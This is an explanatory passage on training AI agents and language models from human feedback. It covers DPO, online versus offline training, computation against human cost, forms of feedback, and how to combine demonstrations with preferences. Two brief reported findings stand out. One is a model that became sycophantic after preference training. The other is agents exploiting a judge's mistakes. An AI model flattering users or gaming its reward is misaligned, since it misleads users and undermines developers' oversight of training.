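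Supervised training can also take more computation than reinforcement learning. In *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (October 2026), supervised training took about 17,205 GPU-hours, while the released reinforcement-learning run took 763 and lasted only 40 steps.

### How direct preference optimisation removes the reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs neither a separate reward model nor new answers from the policy. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the best policy under a penalty of strength $\lambda$ for moving away from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. It gives an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ the probability

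$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}}{Z(x)}.$$

$Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer, which is far too large to compute, but DPO gets rid of it in three steps.

1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \lambda \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \lambda \log Z(x).$$

2. The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so $\lambda \log Z(x)$ is the same for each and cancels out.

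3. Putting this difference into the usual loss for comparisons gives a loss for the policy itself:

$$L = -\log \sigma\bigl(\lambda\,[\ell(y_w) - \ell(y_l)]\bigr).$$

Here $y_w$ is the answer the person preferred, $y_l$ is the other one, and $\sigma$ is the Bradley-Terry model's S-shaped function. As in KTO, $\ell$ is the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's current probability to its probability before training. Before training, both values of $\ell$ are 0, so the predicted probability of the person's choice is 50 percent and the loss is 0.69. If $\lambda = 0.1$ and training multiplies the preferred answer's probability by 20 and halves the other's, the predicted probability rises to 59 percent and the loss falls to 0.53.

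Training makes larger corrections for pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model's output could degenerate without this weighting.

DPO was tested on models with up to 6 billion parameters. On summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 rated DPO's version above the original poster's 61 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. In direct comparisons, people chose DPO's summary over PPO's 58 percent of the time.

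*Overlap, Unique and Conflict*, from September 2026, gives a rough idea of the difference in computation. Three passes through the training data took 11 hours for supervised fine-tuning and 33 hours for DPO, each on a single GPU. GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that writes several answers to each prompt, took about 80 hours on two to four GPUs, or roughly five to ten times as many GPU-hours as DPO.

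### When online training is worth the extra computation

DPO normally trains offline, on a fixed set of comparisons. Online methods generate new answers from the policy during training and score them with a reward model. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) point out that the advantage of online training is puzzling, because a reward model learned from the same comparisons adds no new information about what people want. They prove that the two approaches reach the same policy if optimisation is perfect and the policy and reward model can represent the same reward functions.

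They then compared the two approaches on the Reddit summaries, using DPO for both to rule out differences between algorithms. In the online version, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, a reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new pair for DPO, with no extra human feedback.

Online training beat offline training by about 10 to 12 percentage points, measured by how often GPT-4o preferred the resulting summaries to reference summaries. The gap was about the same whether training used all the human comparisons or only a small part. A second pass of offline training did not close the gap. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online training barely helped, so the gain did not seem to come simply from having more examples.

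Swamy and colleagues think online training works better because judging an answer can be simpler than writing one. In a maze, for example, a model can recognise a good route by checking that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but to produce one it has to know the right turn at every junction. Learning the simpler rule first narrows the search to policies that score well under it. In line with this, a reward model much smaller than the policy was about as good at picking the best summary as one the same size as the policy.

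They tested the explanation on two tasks where judging should be no easier than writing. In the first, summaries could have only two words, and online training gained at most about one point. In the second, the score depended on how many words matched a particular human summary in the right order, and online training brought no improvement. To judge well in that task, a model would have to know the human summary, and then it could write it.

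These results support the explanation, but all the experiments involved summaries, and most used a language model as the judge. There is more evidence for the advantage of online methods than for this explanation of it, since Swamy and colleagues also cite earlier studies by several groups that found online methods better.

Suppose the reward model is as large as the policy and all answers have the same length. DPO on one pair then takes about $16N$ operations per token of answer length, including a check of both answers against the starting model. The online version also requires writing and scoring 25 answers, which adds $100N$, so it takes about seven times as much computation.

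### Computation against human time

A worked example shows when such differences matter. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) estimates prices for a model with 4 billion parameters: about 0.02 cents per example for supervised fine-tuning and 0.05 cents per prompt for reinforcement learning with an automatic checker. The other assumptions are:

- People earn 30 dollars an hour, and need ten minutes to write an answer or two minutes to compare two.
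- The developer collects either 10,000 written answers or 10,000 comparisons, and goes through them once.
- Reinforcement learning uses 100,000 prompts at 0.1 cents each, double the estimate, to allow for running a reward model.
- Experiments multiply the computation by 100, the upper end of the range that the textbook on human feedback gives for developing a training recipe.

| Method | Human time | Pay | One training run | With experiments |
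|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 1,667 hours | $50,000 | $2 | $200 |
| DPO | 333 hours | $10,000 | $5 | $500 |
| Reward model and reinforcement learning | 333 hours | $10,000 | $104 | $10,400 |

For this small model, human labor costs far more than a single training run. Shortening each comparison by one minute would save $5,000, while switching from reinforcement learning to DPO would save about $100. Computation for reinforcement learning costs as much as the comparisons only when all the experiments are included.

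For a model 100 times as large, computing costs would be about 100 times as high. Including experiments, computing would cost about $1 million for reinforcement learning, $53,000 for DPO and $20,000 for cloning, while pay for the people giving feedback would stay the same. Cloning and DPO would cost about the same in total, and reinforcement learning would be by far the most expensive.

The example doesn't show which method gives the best model for the money, since a model learns different things from 10,000 comparisons than from 10,000 written answers. It also leaves out the demonstrations that developers usually need before they can collect useful comparisons. But developers can reuse human feedback in later experiments, while they must pay for computation each time.

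Paying a person to reward an agent throughout its training is expensive. The Atari agents of Ibarz and colleagues practised for 50 million steps, or 926 hours at the speed of human play. At 30 dollars an hour, paying someone to watch all of it would cost about 27,800 dollars, while the full schedule of 6,800 comparisons would cost about 270. If a simulator ran 1,000 steps a second on a machine costing 1.50 dollars an hour, the practice would add only about 21 dollars. A physical robot can't speed up its practice, so it would need all 926 hours even with a perfect reward model, and someone might have to stay nearby to reset it after each fall.

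## Choosing and combining forms of feedback

The broadest study to directly compare ratings, comparisons and demonstrations found that no form was best overall. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) simulated these three forms and three others: corrections, which improve on something the agent did; descriptions, which give a reward to a whole group of similar situations; and comparisons between two descriptions. The ten test environments were six robots that walk, run or swim, one robot-arm task and three driving tasks.

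### Six forms of feedback in ten environments

A program produced 10,000 pieces of feedback for each form. It took clips of up to 50 steps from agents at every stage of training. It rated clips from 1 to 10 by dividing the range of returns into ten equal bands, and compared pairs of clips by picking the one with the higher return, leaving out near-ties. The demonstrations came from expert agents trained on the true reward. A reward model then learned from each set of feedback, using regression for ratings and the Bradley-Terry loss for comparisons. For demonstrations, it learned to prefer the expert's clips to random behaviour. Five new agents then trained with the reward models for each form in each environment.

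Ratings, comparisons and demonstrations ranked differently from one environment to the next. Other forms matched or beat comparisons, the usual choice, across the environments. Demonstrations were the best of all six forms on Swimmer, a swimming robot. Descriptions and comparisons of descriptions generally did best, but they would be hard to collect from people. With less feedback, performance dropped relatively little for comparisons and more for ratings.

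Metz and colleagues then added random errors, giving some clips the wrong rating and reversing the order of some pairs with similar returns. This made the reward models learned from ratings and comparisons agree much less with the true reward. The models learned from demonstrations had agreed with it less to begin with, but their agreement fell less, so the gap narrowed. The agents' performance often changed surprisingly little, and moderate errors sometimes even improved it. One possible reason is that these errors mostly affect pairs of nearly equal clips, so the reward model learns more from pairs that clearly differ.

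The test favored demonstrations, because the program only added noise to an expert's recorded situations and actions. A clumsy person would drift into new situations and make further mistakes there. In the grid experiments with MAVRL, errors in demonstrations did far more harm than errors in comparisons or ratings.

### Accurate reward models and good agents

A reward model's agreement with the true reward was a poor predictor of how well the agent would do. On Humanoid, a simulated human body, agents performed nearly as well as the expert even though the reward models, especially those learned from demonstrations, agreed poorly with the true reward. On Ant, agreement was high, but the agents still fell short of the expert.

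A developer has to train an agent on a reward model to find out how good the model is. Two reward functions can differ at almost every step and still favour the same behaviour, for example when they differ by a potential-based reward. A reward model can also be right about every recorded clip but wrong about a movement that no clip contains, and an agent may discover that movement.

Metz and colleagues also put the predictions of all six reward models on the same scale and averaged them. The average did as well as the best single form on HalfCheetah, the two-legged running robot, but no better than a typical single form on Walker2d, a two-legged walking robot. A plain average gives a poor reward model as much influence as a good one. In a preliminary experiment on HalfCheetah, corrections were the weakest form, and every pair of forms without corrections did better than either form alone.

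A second version gave more weight to confident models. Each reward model made several predictions, and its weight was one divided by their standard deviation. If one model predicts 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1 and another predicts 0 with a standard deviation of 0.4, their weights are 10 and 2.5, and the combined prediction is 0.8. This weighting helps only if the less accurate models are also less confident, and Metz and colleagues suspect that their models' confidence was poorly calibrated.

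These experiments can't settle which form of feedback to ask people for. The simulated ratings came from the same returns as the comparisons, so they didn't have the drift in scale that makes human ratings unreliable. Each form also got 10,000 pieces of feedback, regardless of how much effort people would need to provide them. At the speeds White and colleagues measured, a person would need about 12 hours for 10,000 ratings and 19 hours for 10,000 comparisons, and probably nobody could steer a simulated humanoid well enough to demonstrate anything. The clips included expert behaviour from the start, so there were good attempts to rate highly or prefer. These would be missing in a task where the agent has to find good behaviour by itself.

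### Why demonstrations usually come first

Ibarz and colleagues gave their Atari agents demonstrations first because some games were too hard to explore without them. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, found that starting with demonstrations helps even when exploration is easy, because they show which questions are still worth asking the person giving feedback.

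The DemPref method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as a robot arm's height and its distance from an obstacle. It uses the demonstrations to calculate the probability of each set of weights, with the same exponential formula as maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. It then chooses comparisons one at a time by expected information gain and updates the probabilities after each answer.

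Suppose a person wants a robot to put a cup on the left or right of a table, and to carry it quickly or slowly, with all four combinations equally likely. She steers the robot with a keyboard, so her demonstration shows the place but not the speed. If the demonstration comes first, the robot can then ask about the speed, and it learns 2 bits in total. If the question comes first, asking about the place looks just as useful as asking about the speed. If the robot asks about the place, it learns 1 bit, and the demonstration that follows adds nothing.

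The general proof works the same way. Let $w$ be the weights and $D$ the demonstrations. The total information about the weights is

$$I(w; D) + I(w; \text{answers} \mid D).$$

The first term is the same in either order. The second term is what the answers add to the demonstrations, and it is larger when the algorithm can choose questions about what the demonstrations left unclear. Starting with demonstrations is therefore at least as good as ending with them.

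This result applies to demonstrations that the robot collects passively, with the person deciding what to show. If the robot could request a demonstration of a particular situation, the best order would depend on how informative each request was and how much effort it took. The proof also assumes that people demonstrate equally well before and after answering questions. Someone who learns the task by watching the robot's clips might do better to demonstrate later. The argument is weaker for a series of questions than for a single one, because DemPref picks each question for its immediate benefit, and Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that this is not guaranteed to find the best series.

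They also derived a rule for when to stop. If $c(Q)$ is the cost of question $Q$, the robot should stop asking as soon as

$$\max_Q \bigl[\, I(w; \text{answer to } Q) - c(Q) \,\bigr] < 0.$$

The designer has to decide how much information a comparison must provide to be worth the person's time. If the minimum is 0.1 bits, the robot stops asking when its best question is expected to provide less. It doesn't have to plan further ahead, because earlier answers cannot, on average, make a later question more informative.

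### How much one demonstration saves

Bıyık and colleagues tested DemPref with simulated people on three tasks: driving on a motorway, landing a spacecraft and reaching for a target with a Fetch robot arm. They measured how closely the estimated weights matched the true ones. One demonstration plus ten comparisons did as well as 30 comparisons alone in the driving task, 35 in the landing task and 20 in the arm task.

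One demonstration thus replaced 10 to 25 comparisons. If a comparison takes seven seconds, this saves one to three minutes, so a demonstration that takes five minutes to prepare would not save time overall. But in a test with real people, the computer took about 45 seconds to generate each question, so one demonstration would save roughly 8 to 19 minutes of waiting.

Three demonstrations helped more than one in the landing task and, at first, in the driving task. In the arm task, three were worse than one but better than none. Bıyık and colleagues attribute this to poor demonstrations, since the arm is much harder to control. Several poor demonstrations made the algorithm confident in the wrong weights, which the comparisons then had to correct.

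In another experiment, giving a near-perfect demonstration before 15 comparisons was consistently but only slightly better than giving it afterwards, while leaving out the demonstration made a much larger difference.

Fifteen people also taught a real Fetch robot arm to reach a target while staying low and avoiding a box. They thought the robot did the task better after one demonstration and 15 comparisons than after five demonstrations. They also preferred teaching it with the combination, although they did not find it easier. Many had struggled to steer the arm. When trained only on demonstrations, the robot sometimes put so much weight on avoiding the box that it never reached for the target.

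### Learning from both at once

When training moves from demonstrations to preferences, the agent may forget what only the demonstrations showed. LEOPARD, a method by Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, avoids this by training one reward model on all the feedback throughout. It treats a demonstration as a trajectory that is better than everything the agent has done. If the person ranks her demonstrations, each one is also better than those below it. The probability of choosing trajectory $\tau$ over all the worse ones is

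$$P(\tau) = \frac{e^{R(\tau)}}{e^{R(\tau)} + \sum_{\tau' \text{ worse}} e^{R(\tau')}}.$$

With predicted returns of 3 for a demonstration and 1 and 0 for two attempts by the agent, the probability of choosing the demonstration over both attempts is 84 percent. With only one worse trajectory, the formula is the Bradley-Terry model, so the same formula also works for pairwise comparisons.

The table shows average true returns over 16 runs with simulated feedback. The staged method trained a reward model on demonstrations using inverse reinforcement learning, then trained the same model on preferences. Training on both forms used half as many demonstrations as training on demonstrations alone, and half as many preferences as training on preferences alone.

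| Task | Staged, both forms | LEOPARD, both forms | LEOPARD, preferences only | LEOPARD, demonstrations only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah | 1,540 | 5,650 | 4,960 | 5,020 |
| Cliff Walking | 1 | 670 | −252 | 580 |
| Lunar Lander | −1,720 | −140 | −163 | −34 |
| Ant | −766 | 2,630 | 1,510 | 3,000 |

LEOPARD did far better than the staged method on every task, but the staged method was a weak baseline. Inverse reinforcement learning with twice as many demonstrations and no preferences beat it on all four tasks, which suggests that the preference stage did more harm than good. LEOPARD also used rankings of the demonstrations, which the staged method could not use.

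The last three columns are weaker evidence for combining demonstrations and preferences. Using both gave a higher average than preferences alone on all four tasks. It beat demonstrations alone on only two, and chance could explain the differences from demonstrations alone on all four. The demonstrations came from agents trained on the true reward, so they were better than many people could provide.

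LEOPARD's assumption could also cause problems once an agent outperforms its teacher, because the reward model would still learn that the demonstrations are better than anything the agent does. The automatic labels in the Atari experiments had this effect in Breakout.

### Using a demonstration to interpret preferences

A preference doesn't show which moment in a clip decided it. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use a demonstration to guess. For each step $t$ of a clip, their method, SPW, finds the most similar step in the demonstration and measures the distance $d_t$ between them. The step then gets the weight

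$$w_t = \frac{e^{-d_t/\kappa}}{\sum_{k} e^{-d_k/\kappa}},$$

where $\kappa$ controls how strongly the weights favour similar steps. The Bradley-Terry model uses the weighted sum of rewards instead of the plain sum. With $\kappa = 0.7$ and distances of 0, 0.7 and 1.4, three steps get weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the step most like the demonstration gets most of the credit.

Gao, Shi and colleagues tested this on eight robot-arm tasks with a fixed collection of trajectories, one demonstration and 100 simulated preferences. SPW had an average success rate of 62 percent, compared with 45 percent for preferences alone, 42 percent for cloning the demonstration before learning from preferences, and 22 percent for training the reward model on the demonstration first.

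These results are compatible with the case for starting with demonstrations in Atari games. An agent that learns from a fixed collection of trajectories never explores, so a cloned starting policy can't lead it to anything new. A single demonstration also provides very little data for cloning.

With 200 preferences from real people, SPW succeeded 56 percent of the time at closing a box and 70 percent at sweeping an object into a hole. A method that learned from preferences alone reached 19 and 39 percent. SPW may work less well when people reject a clip because of a mistake. If the arm drops the object, that moment probably looks unlike anything in the demonstration, so SPW gives it little weight even though it is why the person rejected the clip.

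### Joint training for language models

A language model is usually trained first to imitate written answers, and a separate reward model then learns only from comparisons. *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) argues that this wastes what the written answers show about people's preferences.

The AIHF method alternates between two steps. First, the policy learns to maximise the current reward. Then the reward model learns from comparisons as usual, and also by inverse reinforcement learning, which raises the reward for the written answers and lowers it for the policy's own answers.

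A simplified example shows how staged and joint training can give different results. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, A and B. Of 100 people who wrote an answer, 60 wrote A, but A won only one of four comparisons with B. Staged training multiplies the two sets of odds, $\frac{60}{40} \times \frac{1}{3} = 0.5$, so the four comparisons outweigh the 100 demonstrations and the final policy gives A 33 percent of the time. Joint training pools the data, so the policy gives A $(60+1)/(100+4)$, or 59 percent, of the time.

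Pooling demonstrations and comparisons is sensible if people express the same preferences when they write an answer as when they choose one. If people write mediocre answers but recognise better ones, a large set of written answers would push the policy towards mediocre answers. AIHF lets a developer reduce this effect by giving the demonstrations less weight.

In tests with models of 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, another reward model scored AIHF's answers higher than those from staged training. AIHF also did better than the alternatives on a set of six standard benchmarks with a 7-billion-parameter model. The smaller models' "demonstrations" were answers that people had preferred in an existing dataset, so the experiments did not test how well AIHF learns from answers that people wrote. Li and colleagues warn that joint training may take much more computation.

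### The language-model pipeline today

Most developers still train in stages. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the standard sequence as supervised fine-tuning, reward modelling and reinforcement learning, and notes that companies usually repeat it as they keep collecting new preferences and updating their reward models.

Many developers now add reinforcement learning with rewards from automatic checks to preference training, or use it instead. *DéjàQ* (2026) gives two typical checks, which are comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution and running a program against a set of tests. The reward is 1 if the output passes and 0 if it fails. These tasks have a reward function, so no one has to judge each answer. According to the practical guide *What Broke & Why* (2026), developers often skip preference training when they train models for reasoning or agent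 work that a program can check.

Supervised fine-tuning still comes before reinforcement learning in most of these projects, partly because an agent needs some successful attempts to learn from. *KnowGPO* (2026) describes a search agent that first learned from about 8,100 trajectories, which combined human demonstrations with annotation by models. It then practised on only 649 questions, all of which it already answered correctly about half the time. It made 16 attempts at each question and learned from the differences between them. An agent that succeeds 1 percent of the time would fail all 16 attempts in 85 percent of cases, while one that succeeds half the time would almost never fail all 16.

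Better fine-tuning before reinforcement learning also appears to improve the results. In a test for the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), versions of a small model that predicted text better after fine-tuning later earned higher rewards from the same amount of reinforcement learning.

Many of the demonstrations no longer come from people. The *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) describes taking short, direct answers from open-source models and filtering them for difficulty and correctness. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports a less common order for three of its six models, which were fine-tuned after reinforcement learning, mainly on trajectories from two other models.

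Preferences can also come from models. The developers of OLMo 3 used fine-tuning, then DPO, then automatically checked rewards. Their DPO data contained about 260,000 pairs, according to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026). A GPT model judged the answers in 125,000 of these pairs, and a rule of thumb decided which answer was better in another 125,000. After DPO, the 7-billion-parameter model sycophantically agreed with users more than twice as often, and the later stage did not correct this. Rewarding correct answers can't be expected to remove a habit that doesn't appear in the tasks being checked.

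Where no exact check exists, developers still need a judge. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes using automatic checks where possible and a learned reward model for other prompts. *Marco DeepResearch* (2026) describes a research agent whose answers go first to a fast language model for grading, then to a stronger one if the first grade is uncertain. These judges make it practical to score every attempt, but their biases can carry over to the agent, and the agent can exploit their mistakes, as with any reward model.

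### A guide to choosing

If a program can check the result reliably, a developer should use the check and save people's time for what it misses. Otherwise, five questions narrow the choice.

| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Can a person do the task with the agent's controls? | Start with a few good demonstrations | Start with comparisons or ratings |
| Can a person tell better attempts from worse ones? | Use judgements to improve on the demonstrations | Give judges more time or help, or rely on expert demonstrations |
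| Can people score attempts consistently? | Use ratings, which are faster | Use comparisons |
| Does untrained behaviour rarely come close to success? | Use demonstrations, or let the agent explore before asking people | Demonstrations are optional |
| Is human time scarcer than computation? | Train a reward model and let the agent practise on it | Use cloning or DPO |

The second question matters most for how good the agent can become, while the first and fourth matter most at the start of training. The answer to the third can change with the design of the scale. For example, people who can't use ten levels consistently may still agree on "success" and "failure".

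The hardest case is a task that nobody can demonstrate and the agent almost never gets right by chance. Varied exploration, credit for partial progress, and starting with an easier version of the task can all help.

Sometimes the answers conflict. Having little human time favours a reward model and long practice, but a real robot can't practise quickly. The choice then depends on the task, as three examples show.

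### Loading a dishwasher

A person can guide a robot arm by hand to put a plate in a rack. Random movements would almost never succeed and would break plates. The developer should therefore start with demonstrations and clone them, using action chunks to limit the growth of errors. Some demonstrations should begin with the plate tilted or the arm slightly out of place, so that the robot learns to recover.

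Once the robot succeeds about half the time, a person can mark each attempt as a success or a failure. This two-level rating needs little calibration and is most informative near that success rate. A comparison would require a second attempt, which takes another minute of robot time. Comparisons make more sense for qualities that people find hard to score, such as how gently the robot handles glasses, and people can make them from recorded videos.

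### A graceful walk for a six-legged robot

Suppose a film studio wants a simulated six-legged creature to walk gracefully. With three joints per leg, a demonstrator would have to control 18 joints at once. Nobody can write a formula for grace. If people scored the clips, their scores would probably drift as the walk improved, but they can say which of two clips looks better.

Comparisons suit this task from the start. The creature can first explore by itself, as in PEBBLE, so that people see varied movements instead of random twitching. The studio should keep collecting comparisons throughout training so that animators notice any strange movements that the reward model overrates. Practice in simulation is easy to run, so it makes sense to save the animators' time with a reward model. An hour of comparisons was enough to teach a backflip, although a subtle quality like grace may need more.

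### Explaining blood tests to patients

Doctors can write explanations of blood test results for a language model to imitate, but their time is expensive. The model already writes passable explanations, so exploration is not the main difficulty. It needs demonstrations mainly to learn the right format and tone, and a few hundred may be enough.

After that, doctors can compare pairs of answers. A choice alone doesn't distinguish a missed warning sign from a clumsy sentence, so the developer should also ask how much the difference matters. Whitfill and Slocum asked this too, and it took little extra time.

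Suppose the developer can pay for 200 hours of doctors' time. Writing 300 answers at ten minutes each takes 50 hours. The remaining 150 hours allow 3,000 comparisons at three minutes each, or 1,500 at six minutes. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, three minutes was too short for many readers to notice wrong answers. But in tests by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance.

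The developer could avoid this conflict by starting with a reward model already trained on general comparisons and correcting it with 1,500 careful medical ones. A program can also check that every number in the answer matches the laboratory report. This would catch copying errors without using the doctors' time, but an answer could pass the check and still give the patient the wrong advice.
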